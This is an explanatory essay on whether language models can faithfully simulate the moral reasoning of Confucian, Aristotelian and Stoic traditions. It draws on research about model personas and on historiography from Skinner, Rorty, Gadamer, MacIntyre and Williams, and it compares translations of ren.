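# Can language models faithfully simulate the moral reasoning of historical ethical traditions?

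## What does it mean for a language model to simulate a moral tradition?

A simulated thinker is a language model made to answer as a named historical person, such as Confucius or Aristotle, or as a member of a school, such as the Stoics. An ethical tradition is a line of thinkers who share texts, concepts and questions and argue over them across generations. To simulate a tradition, a model therefore has to follow its reasoning as well as imitate its voice. A convincing Stoic has to reach the conclusions that Stoic premises support, including those that a present-day reader finds strange or repellent. A chatbot can produce text that sounds Stoic in a few seconds, but it is harder to establish how closely that text follows Stoic reasoning, which depends partly on how language models work.

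### How a language model comes to speak as other people

A language model is a program that predicts text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the task as predicting which tokens (words or parts of words) are most likely to come next in a sequence, if the sequence comes from the same source as the model's training text. In symbols, the model is a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its prediction errors over an enormous collection of writing. To write, the model draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

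A language model's grasp of Stoicism consists of whatever helped it predict texts by and about Stoics. On the public internet, those texts range from translations of Seneca to exam notes, self-help books and forum posts. Training does not single out Stoic doctrine or give Seneca extra weight because he was a Stoic himself.

Predicting text well requires keeping track of who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama, and continuing a forum discussion requires some model of the people in it. The paper calls the characters that a language model learns this way personas. Confucius is presumably among them, since he appears in translations, textbooks and many misattributed quotations.

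In a second stage, post-training, developers run the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the parameters so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developers prefer. Marks and colleagues see this as refining one persona out of many, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Companies write down the Assistant's values. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organised the intended behaviour of the company's models around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Many readers will find this ideal unobjectionable, but it is recognisably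 modern, and a reader of the *Analects* would not guess that it belonged near the top of the list. The document leaves open how far these values affect a reply that a model gives in someone else's name.

Models keep their other personas after post-training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including consultant, ghost, bard and prophet. They averaged each model's internal activity for each role and found the main direction along which the roles differed. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to professionals such as consultants and reviewers, and the default Assistant was almost at the professional end. They could examine the pretrained version of only one model, and they found nearly the same directions in it. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers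 a model towards one region of this space of personas but "only loosely tethers" it there.

So a model can leave its default character, but often only partly. When asked to be a lawyer, the models in this experiment typically gave legal advice while still calling themselves language models. The researchers mapped types of character, not the great moral philosophers, so we can only guess where a simulated Confucius would fall. He might be far from the default Assistant, near the hermits and prophets. But the traits closest to the default Assistant included calm, patient, moderate and diplomatic. These traits also fit the popular picture of a sage, so a model asked to play one may not have to change much.

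Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part, because the model does not settle on a character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model asked to think of an object does not pick one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier answers, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Their argument is conceptual and concerns models before post-training. If it holds for simulated thinkers, a simulated Aristotle has no settled view on a question the conversation has not yet touched, and two runs may give different views, both compatible with everything said so far.

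### Four ways to make a simulated thinker

The methods differ in how deep they go.

| Method | What the maker does | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | Tells a general-purpose model in its instructions whom to answer as | Nothing lasting: the instruction only makes some continuations likelier than others |
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further on a small, chosen set of texts | The parameters shift, on top of everything the model learned before |
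| Retrieval | Fetches passages from a chosen library and places them before the model when it answers | Nothing in the parameters: the model has different text in front of it |
| Period training | Trains a model from the start only on texts written before a chosen date | Everything: no parameter owes anything to later writing |

Persona prompting takes only a sentence, and most people who talk to a simulated philosopher probably use it. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on shaping models' personalities, describes it as "Gets shockingly far, but not stable". The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models break character over long dialogues and changes of scene, and that instructions about style alone do not prevent this.

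An early attempt to do better by fine-tuning relied on another language model to write the training material. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) built nine characters, including Julius Caesar, Isaac Newton and Socrates. For each, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a profile, normally the person's Wikipedia page, and had it list scenes that could have happened in that life and then write them out, with dialogue and inner thoughts. For Socrates, they trained a small open model, LLaMA 7B, on about 1,600 scenes totalling 896,000 words. Those scenes reflect Plato only as far as the encyclopedia article or GPT-3.5's own training did. The trained characters did better in interviews than general models of similar size. But the interviews, scored by another language model, tested whether a character was believable and remembered its life, and a Socrates can do both while holding opinions that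 no ancient source gives him.

Fine-tuning can also change more than its maker intends. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then, when asked an unrelated question, said there were 38 American states, as if it were the nineteenth century. They interpret this as the model inferring what sort of person would write that way. The effect could help someone building a period character, or hurt if the training texts show signs of a modern author.

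Retrieval changes what the model reads without changing the model itself. In *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026), it serves as memory for simulated characters modelled on ordinary bloggers, who look up relevant past episodes before each reply. To simulate a philosopher, the model would retrieve passages from the philosopher's works. *PersonaArena* also warns that in any test with famous names, a model may have memorised the characters as common knowledge and not be reasoning from their point of view.

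Period training is the most radical and most expensive method. One of the largest examples is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) stress in *Time Machine Experiments* that its limits come from its training text, whereas a prompted model only imitates such limits. Developers can combine methods, and Talkie's developers also post-trained it to hold a conversation.

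### Three traditions and the state of their texts

Early Confucianism begins with Confucius (551–479 BCE), a teacher and sometime official in the Chinese state of Lu. He held that people become good by cultivating *ren*, the central virtue, often translated as humaneness. They cultivate it through *li*, the ritual and proper conduct that belong to their roles as child, parent, subject or ruler. Confucius left no book of his teachings. His disciples and their disciples compiled the *Analects*, about five hundred short sayings and exchanges in twenty books, and scholars still disagree about how many generations that took. In the fourth century BCE, Mencius added a theory of human nature. He argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, and that this untaught reaction is the sprout from which *ren* grows. The *Mencius*, which he or his students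 compiled, has longer arguments than the *Analects* and includes named opponents.

Aristotle (384–322 BCE) argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the highest human good is *eudaimonia*, the Greek name for the best human life, which he defines as activity of the soul in accordance with virtue over a complete life. Virtues of character come from habit. Each lies in a mean between excess and deficiency, and finding that mean in a given case takes practical wisdom. The *Politics* continues the inquiry, since Aristotle thinks human beings are political animals who can live well only in a community with the right laws. Both works appear to be lecture notes or working papers for use in his school. They are compressed and repetitive, and three of the ten books of the *Nicomachean Ethics* also belong to another treatise, the *Eudemian Ethics*. The polished dialogues he wrote for a wider public survive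 only in fragments.

The losses are worse for Stoicism. Zeno of Citium founded the school in Athens around 300 BCE, and Chrysippus, its greatest systematiser, reportedly wrote more than seven hundred works. No treatise by either survives whole, so historians reconstruct their views from quotations and summaries in later authors, some of them hostile. The complete Stoic books that people read today come from the Roman period, three centuries or more after Zeno. Some are the letters and essays of Seneca (died 65 CE), a rich statesman who wrote for publication. Others record the teaching of Epictetus (about 50–135 CE), who was born into slavery and published nothing. His student Arrian wrote up his classes as the *Discourses* and the short *Handbook*. The school taught that virtue is the only good and is enough for happiness. It called health, money and even life "indifferent", though it held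 that some indifferent things are reasonable to prefer. It also taught that passions such as grief and anger rest on false judgements about what is good or bad.

The surviving texts limit how faithfully a model can simulate a moral tradition. A simulated Confucius can at best match the Confucius of the *Analects*, whom several generations of followers shaped. A prompt for "a Stoic" doesn't specify whether the answer should follow Chrysippus, whose arguments are mostly lost, or Epictetus, whose teaching style is easy to copy.

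### One dilemma, two vocabularies

In an invented case, a man of thirty is offered work in a distant city, but his widowed father is in poor health and wants him to stay. He asks a simulated Confucius, which replies that devotion to a parent flows from *ren* and is more than obedience, that he should raise the matter with the respect that *li* requires, and that a son who neglects his own growth cannot truly honour his father. He then asks a simulated Aristotle, which replies that virtue lies in a mean between selfishness and self-sacrifice, that practical wisdom attends to the particulars, and that *eudaimonia* requires him to develop his abilities. Both suggest that he might take the job, arrange good care for his father and stay in contact, through frequent calls in the first reply and regular visits in the second.

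Each reply uses its tradition's terms passably, but apart from those terms the two replies give the same advice, which a sensible counsellor might give today without drawing on any philosophy.

The texts give reasons for the man to stay, but neither invented reply mentions any. In the *Analects*, Confucius tells his followers not to travel far while their parents are alive or, if they must, to have a definite destination. Aristotle argues that a son can never repay his father for his existence and upbringing, and that parents have the first claim on their children's support, although he denies that a father is owed obedience in everything. A Confucian could still tell the man to go, since the saying allows for it, and so could an Aristotelian, but each would have to address the reasons against going. Those reasons differ, because Confucius is concerned with how a son conducts himself and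 Aristotle with a debt inside an unequal friendship.

A modern gloss is a restatement that keeps an old doctrine's vocabulary but replaces its commitments with present-day ones. Agreement between two simulated thinkers does not prove that a gloss has occurred, because traditions do sometimes agree. A gloss may occur because the Assistant's values show through the persona, or because the model is repeating modern popularisers who had already modernised the doctrine. A reply can also be faithful in one respect, such as style or knowledge, but not in another, such as doctrine or reasoning.

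### What people use simulated thinkers for

Teaching is the most established use. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) lists simulating historical, political and artistic figures as one of five main ways the humanities and social sciences are adopting language models. Another review, *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), describes HistoryLens, a tool in which students talk with figures from the past to understand their circumstances. In class, a teacher can compare the model's reply with the original text and teach from any discrepancy. A student who works alone and has not read the *Analects* lacks that check, and may well remember the model's interpretation as Confucius's own teaching.

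When researchers use a model to study the past, its errors can be recorded as findings because no one from that time is alive to correct them. Safer studies avoid making claims about what people in the past believed. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people predict the moral judgements of either Talkie or a current model, GPT-5.5. Afterwards, those who had worked with Talkie showed less of the common illusion that people used to be more moral than they are now. This result is about people living today, and the researchers state that talking to such a model does not establish what a past population believed. A historian who wanted to know how Stoics would have judged a new case would need a far more accurate model than this experiment did.

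Moral advice raises a different difficulty, because the person asking may act on the answer. People take such advice seriously. In an experiment cited in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), participants rated the moral reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly above that of an expert ethicist. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues had 124 people discuss twenty dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules (deontology) or from overall welfare (utilitarianism). Each group moved towards its chatbot's theory, but its inclination towards the other theory did not change. Both shifts remained two weeks later without further contact, though the one towards rules had weakened somewhat. The chatbots did not pose as Kant or Mill, so the experiment does not show whether a famous name would add to the effect.

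It is not clear that a model giving advice should be faithful to the tradition it simulates. A faithful simulation of Aristotle would defend slavery, as he does in the *Politics*, and a user with a sick father may get better advice from the modern gloss. But the gloss misrepresents where that advice comes from. The man in the example believes that two ancient traditions independently support the same choice, when he has heard one modern opinion twice, so he may board the train with more confidence than he should.

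## What counts as being faithful to a past thinker?

Claiming that a modern interpretation misrepresents Aristotle assumes a standard for representing him well. Historians and philosophers have argued over what that standard should be since the 1960s, with books and lectures by human scholars in mind. Several of their proposals also apply to simulated thinkers, but they conflict, and the strictest would rule out most of the questions people ask a chatbot.

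### What the author could have accepted

The strictest proposal comes from Quentin Skinner, a Cambridge historian of political thought. His essay "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969) attacked colleagues who read the classics as contributions to timeless debates. Asard's *Quentin Skinner and His Critics* traces the argument through this essay and Skinner's later papers. Skinner began with historians who expect an author to address a set list of topics in political philosophy. They look for the author's view on each one, and he thought this habit produces several kinds of error, which he called mythologies.

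In the mythology of doctrines, a historian expects a past author to have a theory on some topic, and either builds one from a few scattered remarks or blames the author for lacking one. Lamb, in *Quentin Skinner’s Revised Historical Contextualism*, repeats one of Skinner's examples. A historian who considers the separation of executive and legislative power timeless may "find" it in Marsilius of Padua, although the idea emerged two centuries after he died. Chatbots are especially prone to this error. If a user asks a simulated Confucius for his theory of human rights, the chatbot is expected to give one, and it can build it from a few lines of the *Analects* about treating others well.

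Historians fall into the mythology of coherence when they find a system where the author left none. David Hume's political works may not form a system, but a historian who expects one will reread them until they seem to. Skinner called the result a history of "thoughts which no one ever actually succeeded in thinking". Aristotle's readers face a similar temptation. Most of the *Nicomachean Ethics* describes an active life among fellow citizens, but the last book ranks contemplation higher, and specialists still dispute how the two fit together. A simulated Aristotle that reconciles them in a sentence settles a question that his text leaves open.

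In what Skinner called the mythology of prolepsis, the historian confuses what a work later came to mean with what its author was doing. Locke may deserve to be called a founder of liberalism, but he did not set out to found it. Some founders of cognitive therapy in the twentieth century drew on Epictetus, and a simulated Epictetus that offers techniques for managing anxiety reflects that later use rather than the purpose of his teaching. Skinner also described a mythology of parochialism, in which the historian infers influence from a chance resemblance between two texts.

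Skinner's own method relied on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people do things by speaking, and can use the same words to warn, promise or mock. When Machiavelli writes that princes must learn when not to be virtuous, the sentence is easy to understand, but a reader who knows only *The Prince* will miss that he was attacking the moral conventions of a genre of advice books for princes. Skinner held that understanding a text means recovering what its author was doing in writing it, which requires knowing the conventions that the author and his first readers shared.

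The argument also yields the rule that nobody may describe what a writer meant or did in a way that the writer "could never be brought to accept as a correct description". The rule works well for judging simulated thinkers. For example, the simulated Aristotle who advised the man with the sick father said that *eudaimonia* required the man to develop his abilities. Aristotle would hardly have accepted this as a statement of his view, because he defined *eudaimonia* in terms of virtue, and a talented swindler can develop his abilities without it.

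Skinner went further and denied that philosophy has any perennial questions. He argued that classic authors were answering their own questions, not ours, and concluded that we must do our own thinking. If he is right, asking a simulated Aristotle about a present-day problem is a mistake, however the model answers. His critics had good replies to this claim. Asard cites the political theorist Joseph Femia, who objected that if every utterance were unique, historians could never compare or generalise, only pile up documents. Lamb distinguishes eternal questions, which exist for all time, from perennial ones, which last a long time. There can be perennial questions even if none are eternal, and only historical evidence can establish whether a particular question has lasted. Lamb also notes that Skinner himself admits "long continuities" in Western moral thought.

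The critics have the better case on this point. Aristotle discusses what a grown son owes his father, and people still ask that question, although the circumstances have changed. Skinner's rule is still useful as a test of what a simulation attributes to a thinker, but it does not forbid attempting a simulation. Scholars still debate how widely the rule applies. *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond*, edited by Blau, collects thirteen chapters on Skinner's essay, including one on ancient Greek political thought, together with a rejoinder by Skinner.

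The rule is also ambiguous in a way that matters a great deal for simulation, because what a person "could be brought to accept" depends on how much one may tell him first.

### Two Aristotles

In *The historiography of philosophy*, the American philosopher Richard Rorty (1984) describes an apparent dilemma. Either we impose our own problems and vocabulary on past thinkers so that we can talk with them, or we explain their errors by the benighted times in which they lived. He argues that we should do both, but separately.

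A historical reconstruction sets out what a thinker would have said to his contemporaries, in terms they shared, and it obeys Skinner's rule. A rational reconstruction sets out what he would say to us, once we had taught him what we think we know. The blog post *Richard Rorty on the Historiography of Philosophy* (2014) quotes the passage in which Rorty contrasts "the Aristotle who walked the streets of Athens" with an ideally reasonable and educated one. The educated Aristotle has learned, for instance, that there are no real essences. (Rorty counted this as knowledge, and many philosophers would not.)

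Rorty thought that historians could in principle agree on a historical reconstruction, such as what Locke would have said to Hobbes if Hobbes had lived a few decades longer. Someone might even find a manuscript in which Locke imagined the conversation, which could confirm the reconstruction. Rorty expected no such agreement about rational reconstructions, because followers of Frege, Popper and Heidegger would each re-educate Plato differently before arguing with him.

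Rorty, Skinner and the philosopher J. B. Schneewind edited the volume containing Rorty's essay, and their introduction includes a fantasy that shows how one Aristotle turns into the other. As *The Intellectual History of Europe* (2012) recounts it, every thinker mentioned in a thousand-volume history comes back to life and receives a copy. Each starts with the passages about himself, then reads backwards and forwards until he has mastered the whole set. After the first few pages, Aristotle could judge whether the historians had understood him. By the last volume he would have views on Kant, and it would be hard to say which of those views he had always held.

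The question "What would Aristotle say about organ markets?" is about the educated Aristotle. Surgeons first transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954, so someone would have to explain to him that an organ can go on working in another person's body, that far more patients need kidneys than receive them, and that some people would sell one. He would also need to learn new biology, since he believed that animals have kidneys for their benefit and not out of necessity.

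Once Aristotle has been taught about kidney markets, someone has to decide which of his other beliefs to keep, and his answer depends on that choice. In the *Politics* he condemns trade that pursues money without limit, and a reader who applies that argument to brokers will have him oppose the market. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he explains how proportionate exchange holds a community together, and a reader who starts there may have him accept a regulated price. The *Politics* also describes a slave as a living but separate part of his master's body. If nobody corrects that belief, Aristotle might let the master sell the slave's kidney. Almost every modern interpreter would correct it, for good reasons that come from the interpreter rather than from Aristotle.

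No historical discovery could settle what Aristotle would have thought after learning modern medicine. A lost dialogue of his on commerce would help a little, by showing what he thought about buying and selling. By contrast, what he would have said to an Athenian who lent money at interest is a question of historical reconstruction. He discusses the practice in the *Politics*, and a simulation can get his view wrong.

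Faithful simulation is still possible under Rorty's distinction, but "faithful" means something different for each kind of simulation. A historical simulation can be correct, whereas a rational one can at best be well supported by the texts and open about what it has changed. Rorty considered anachronism unobjectionable if the interpreter commits it knowingly. A human author can meet that condition by explaining the updates in a preface. A chatbot usually gives a single first-person answer without indicating which beliefs are Aristotle's and which are updates. Nobody chose those updates individually, since they come from whatever the model absorbed in training.

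Rorty acknowledged that we also talk with the dead because we want assurance that we differ from our ancestors on grounds they could have come to accept. He also warned that we might be conversing with creatures of our own imagination. A simulated Aristotle that renounces slavery in its first sentence offers that assurance without showing what argument could have persuaded the real Aristotle. A rational reconstruction is supposed to provide that argument.

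Starting from the practical problem behind an idea can make such reconstructions less arbitrary. Queloz observes in *Making Past Thinkers Speak to Us Through Pragmatic Genealogies* that historians who insist on context and philosophers who search the past for answers both assume that old ideas are directly relevant to us only if they answer questions we also ask. Queloz looks instead for predicaments we share with past thinkers. Hume's account of property, for example, includes a rule that makes the work of a man's slaves his own property, and no one wants to revive that account. But the concept of property also met a need in Hume's day that people may still have in some form. To apply Aristotle to organ markets, an interpreter would ask what problem his limits on money-making were meant to prevent, and whether a trade in kidneys would cause the same problem. The interpreter still has to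 use judgement, but other scholars can check each step.

### Reading from somewhere

Rorty recommended doing the two reconstructions separately, but he did not believe they were independent. He thought nobody can work out what the dead meant without some idea of how much of it was true, so a reader has to go back and forth between the two many times. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer had made a more general argument in *Truth and Method* (1960). He used the word "horizon" for everything readers can see from where they stand, including assumptions they have inherited and never examined. Some of those assumptions come from the books they are trying to understand. For example, anyone who reads Aristotle in English already uses the words "political" and "virtue", whose histories run back through Latin to him.

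On Gadamer's account, a reader cannot set aside his own horizon and take up Aristotle's. The reader begins with expectations, finds that some of them don't fit the text, and revises them until he understands what the text says and why someone might believe it. Gadamer called this a fusion of horizons, but he asked readers to bring out the tension between the text and the present rather than cover it up.

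If Gadamer is right, nobody can replicate Aristotle's thought without any trace of the present, so failing to do so cannot count against language models in particular. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) also invokes Gadamer, pointing out that no authentic conversation exists between a questioner today and a respondent from 1914, so anyone who builds a model to hold one must compromise between authenticity and fluency.

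But Gadamer's account also suggests that a simulation can fail in a way the original text does not. A reader's understanding improves because he keeps finding things in the text that don't fit his expectations. If a simulated Aristotle leaves out whatever its user would find strange, the user has no occasion to revise his understanding.

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher who helped revive Aristotelian ethics, focused on traditions rather than single authors. In *After Virtue* (1981), he described a living tradition as a "historically extended, socially embodied argument", partly about the goods that define the tradition. On this view, Aquinas continued Aristotle's argument rather than betraying it when he answered questions about charity and grace that Aristotle had never asked. The Confucian scholar Zhu Xi likewise continued an argument when he reinterpreted Mencius in the twelfth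 century. An answer that a tradition's founder never gave can still be faithful to the tradition, provided that it responds to the tradition's earlier arguments and that others in the tradition can dispute it.

MacIntyre's account makes simulation harder in another way. If a tradition is an argument, a simulated Confucian who speaks for "the Confucian view" has left out part of what makes Confucianism a tradition. MacIntyre also held, in a passage that serves as the epigraph to the book chapter *Alasdair MacIntyre’s Tradition-Constituted Inquiry*, that nobody can possess the virtues except as part of a tradition. A language model has no teachers, family or city in the relevant sense, so on this view it could not be courageous or just as an Aristotelian understands those words. It could still set out what an Aristotelian would argue, much as a historian can explain a religion that she does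 not practise. (His separate doubts about translation concern whether it could do so in modern English.)

MacIntyre called his own understanding of the tradition of the virtues "a peculiarly modern understanding", because only someone looking back from modernity could pick out its continuities and breaks. Anyone who asks a model to speak for "the Stoic tradition" is relying on a similar grouping, which historians made in retrospect and which Zeno could not have seen as a whole.

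All of these arguments warn against making people of the past too much like us, but the English philosopher Bernard Williams worried about making them too different. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), he asks why Greek tragedies still make sense to people who live so differently from their first audiences. Part of his answer is that the distance between us and the Greeks is smaller than it appears in many histories. On the view he called progressivist, the early Greeks had primitive ideas of the self, responsibility and freedom, which later ages refined. Williams grants that we differ from the Greeks in many ways but denies that changes in these basic ideas explain the differences.

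In one of Williams's examples, from the *Odyssey*, Telemachus accidentally leaves a storeroom door open and his enemies get weapons from inside. He says the fault is his alone. He did not intend the result, but he knows he caused it and answers for it. A modern reader follows this without any theory of the Homeric mind. Williams treated slavery in a similar spirit. He argued that most Greeks regarded it as a necessity and being enslaved as terrible luck, and that Aristotle was unusual in trying to show that slavery was just. People today also live with arrangements whose justice they would rather not examine.

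Williams's argument therefore implies that a model can attribute familiar thoughts to ancient Greeks without importing them from the present. A model that gives its Greeks an alien psychology to make them sound ancient may be as unfaithful as one that makes them sound like modern counsellors. But Williams drew his argument mainly from Homer and the tragedians, and it concerns ideas such as intention and responsibility, not the doctrines that philosophers built with them. Aristotle and a modern reader may mean much the same thing by doing something "on purpose" and still disagree about what is worth doing. Williams also did not extend the argument to China, so applying it to early Confucians would require separate evidence.

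### Five layers of fidelity

None of these writers had a machine in mind, but together they suggest five things to look for in a simulation. The first is style, because Skinner pays attention to the conventions of a genre. The second is knowledge, which largely accounts for the difference between Rorty's two Aristotles. The third is doctrine, where Skinner's rule about acceptable descriptions applies most directly. The fourth is the thinker's reasoning, which a simulation has to rely on when it answers a new question that no stated position covers. The fifth is internal disagreement, which follows from MacIntyre's view of a tradition as an extended argument.

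| Layer | What a faithful simulation does | What evidence would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Writes in the thinker's manner, or that of a good translation | Readers who know the works cannot pick out the simulated passage among genuine ones |
| Knowledge | Draws on what the thinker could have known and on nothing later | It answers correctly about the thinker's world and never relies on later facts, even silently |
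| Doctrine | Holds the positions found in the texts | Specialists can trace each claim to a passage, and the unwelcome positions appear too |
| Reasoning | Reaches conclusions from the thinker's own premises | It gives the thinker's reasons in unfamiliar cases, and its conclusion changes when a relevant premise does |
| Internal disagreement | Differs where members of the tradition differed | Several simulated members divide over the recorded issues, for the recorded reasons |

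A simulation can match the prose of a period without matching its attitudes. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned a model, and a dating program could hardly tell its prose from genuine writing of 1905–1914, but expert readers still picked out the genuine passages more often. The program looked for signs of date, which a passage can have even when it expresses an attitude that nobody held at the time.

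A reply can likewise stay within what people of a period knew and still express ideas they did not hold. Inference Magazine's *Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model* describes an informal trial in which the writer asked several AI systems why a Viking would cross the sea, in terms a Viking would have understood. The replies drew on Romantic ideas about sublime nature. This is one person's impression and not an experiment, but it illustrates a failure that a quiz about dates and inventions would miss, because such a reply need not contain any fact from after 900. The writer adds that this case was easy to spot, and that the same fault might go unnoticed in a subject the reader knew less well.

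A simulation can state the right doctrine but reason badly. Suppose a simulated Aristotle condemns lending at interest because lenders exploit the poor. The verdict matches the *Politics*, but the reason does not. Aristotle objected that money exists for exchange, and that interest makes money breed more money, which he considered the most unnatural way of getting rich. Both reasons lead to the same verdict on a loan to a poor farmer, so a test that covered only that case would miss the error. If the loan is between two wealthy merchants, the exploitation argument gives little reason to object, while Aristotle's own argument still applies.

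A simulation that reasons well may represent only one side of a school. The Stoic Cleanthes held that a person who has virtue cannot lose it, while Chrysippus, also a Stoic, thought that drunkenness or melancholy could destroy it. If ten simulated Stoics all side with Chrysippus, each answer is well supported by ancient sources, but a user won't learn from them that the school was divided. A tester has to collect many replies to detect this failure.

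A text can fail on one layer and still succeed on another. A plain modern summary of Stoic ethics, for example, fails completely on style but may be excellent on doctrine and reasoning. For moral advice or philosophical teaching, doctrine and reasoning matter more than style, although most users notice style first.

### Why the fair comparison is a scholar's paraphrase

Nobody can check a simulated Aristotle against the man himself. Quoting his text word for word would be faithful, but it would answer only the questions he addressed. The nearest human equivalent of a simulation is a paraphrase by a scholar who knows the texts well and says in new words what Aristotle thought, or what his views imply for a case he did not discuss.

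Scholars can be anachronistic too. Even Skinner conceded in the 1969 essay that historians cannot study a classic writer without bringing some of their own expectations to the text. Experts are also unsure when they judge whether other people's writing is anachronistic. When Underwood and colleagues asked three experts whether passages would be plausible from a writer of 1914, they agreed about 79 per cent of the time, which is only moderate after allowing for chance. They often had to look things up, and they found it hard to say how ethnocentric a writer of that year should sound. Their task concerned English prose from little more than a century ago, whereas the *Analects* is more than two thousand years old and its readers have far less surrounding evidence to consult.

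It would be unfair to fault a model for falling short of a standard that no person meets. A better test would give a model and several scholars the same question and texts, ask for answers of similar length, and have other specialists judge the answers without knowing who wrote them. The scholars' scores would show how well people can do on that question.

Comparing the model to a good scholar also means expecting it to cite passages, state where the evidence ends, and mark where interpretation becomes conjecture, which chatbots often fail to do. These habits are awkward to keep when the model writes in the first person as a past thinker. Aristotle, for example, would not footnote his own views or remark that specialists disagree about what he meant.

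A panel of Aristotle scholars would probably disagree about organ markets. Some might argue for a ban based on his criticism of money-making, and others for a regulated trade based on his account of fair exchange. A model could give either answer and be as faithful to Aristotle as the scholars are, provided that it supported the answer with his texts and listed which of his beliefs it had replaced.

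## Can concepts such as ren and eudaimonia be carried into modern English?

A language model that answers in English as Confucius or Aristotle has to choose English words for their main concepts, just as a scholar paraphrasing them does. If the model calls *ren* "benevolence" or *eudaimonia* "happiness", readers will reason from what those words mean today. They may then infer a different doctrine from the one Confucius or Aristotle taught, even if a respected translation supports every sentence of the answer.

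### *Ren* from the *Analects* to Zhu Xi

Before Confucius, *ren* appeared in the *Book of Odes*, a collection of poetry, where a hunting song uses it to describe a nobleman named Shu. James Legge, a nineteenth-century Scottish missionary, translated it as "kind". Alt (2023), in *A Non-Moral Interpretation of The Original Analects of Confucius*, notes that some later translators prefer "manly" because they think the song praises an aristocrat's strength and courage. In their view, Confucius turned a word for a warrior's qualities into the name of an ethical ideal.

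The *Analects* contains no single definition of *ren*. Confucius explains it at different times as caring for others, as treating people in the street like important guests, and as being slow to speak, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius* recounts. His disciple You Ruo calls good conduct towards parents and elder brothers its root. Confucius rarely grants that anyone has achieved *ren*, and he denies having achieved it himself. The word is related to the Chinese word for a person and sounds the same, so Slingerland (2001), in *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability*, suggests that "truly human" may be the best equivalent, though he leaves *ren* untranslated throughout.

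Mencius made feeling central to *ren*, which he traced to the alarm anyone would feel on seeing a child about to fall into a well. He also ranked what people owe, with affection for their parents first, then *ren* for other people, then a more sparing care for animals.

In the twelfth century, Zhu Xi explained *ren* through a theory of the cosmos that Confucius never mentions. In this theory, everything has a pattern or principle, called *li* (理), which is a different word from the *li* (禮) that means ritual. Zhu Xi called *ren* the principle of love and the virtue of the mind. For him, love is a feeling, and *ren* is whatever in human nature makes that feeling possible. His commentaries were the standard for China's civil service examinations from the fourteenth century until 1905, so a model that draws on later Confucian writing may give his account of *ren* under Confucius's name.

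"Benevolence" is a fairly good translation of *ren* in Mencius. It covers only some of what Confucius says about *ren*, and in Zhu Xi readers could take it to mean the feeling that he distinguished from *ren*.

### Four translations of one sentence

In *Analects* 12.1, the disciple Yan Hui asks about *ren*, and Confucius answers in six characters, *ke ji fu li wei ren*. Literally, this is roughly "overcome self, return to ritual, is *ren*". Yan Hui asks for details, and Confucius tells him to look, listen, speak and move only in accordance with *li* (ritual). The table compares Legge's Victorian version with three modern ones, by D. C. Lau (1979), Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont (1998) and Slingerland (2003).

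| Translator | *ke ji* | *fu li* | *ren* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legge | subdue one's self | return to propriety | perfect virtue |
| Lau | overcoming the self | return to the observance of the rites | benevolence |
| Ames and Rosemont | self-discipline | observing ritual propriety | becoming authoritative in one's conduct |
| Slingerland | restraining yourself | returning to the rites | Goodness |

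To a present-day reader, Legge's "propriety" suggests good manners more than sacrifices and mourning. Ames and Rosemont drop the idea of a return, so their Confucius is less concerned with the past. They chose "authoritative" partly because of how they analyse the written character for ren. Most scholars take its right-hand side to be the number two, but Alt explains that Ames and Rosemont read it as an old form of "above", which suggests a person who stands out among others. Slingerland follows the earlier translator Arthur Waley in writing "Goodness" with a capital letter. Alt complains that this is a vague abstraction and argues for "humanity" instead.

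Chinese readers disagreed about the sentence long before anyone translated it into English. Kieschnick's *Analects 12.1 and the commentarial tradition* traces the dispute to the Han dynasty. Ma Rong, who died in 166 CE, took *ke ji* to mean restraining oneself. A gloss attributed to another Han scholar, Kong Anguo, took *ke* in its other sense of "be able", so that a person who can return to ritual by his own effort is *ren*. The third-century editor He Yan printed both readings side by side. Waley's version, "He who can himself submit to ritual is Good", is close to the second. The two readings differ on whether the self is an obstacle to goodness, as it is for Ma Rong, or what makes goodness possible.

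A simulated Confucius who says "overcome yourself" thus takes one side of a very old argument. Anyone who explains the sentence in modern Chinese has to make the same choice, so the problem is not specific to English.

### What "benevolence" leaves out

Being benevolent means wishing other people well, and perhaps acting on that wish. Someone can be benevolent without observing any rite, for example by secretly sending money to a stranger. If *ren* means benevolence, Confucius's answer to Yan Hui is puzzling, because it is hard to see how avoiding improper sights would make anyone wish others well.

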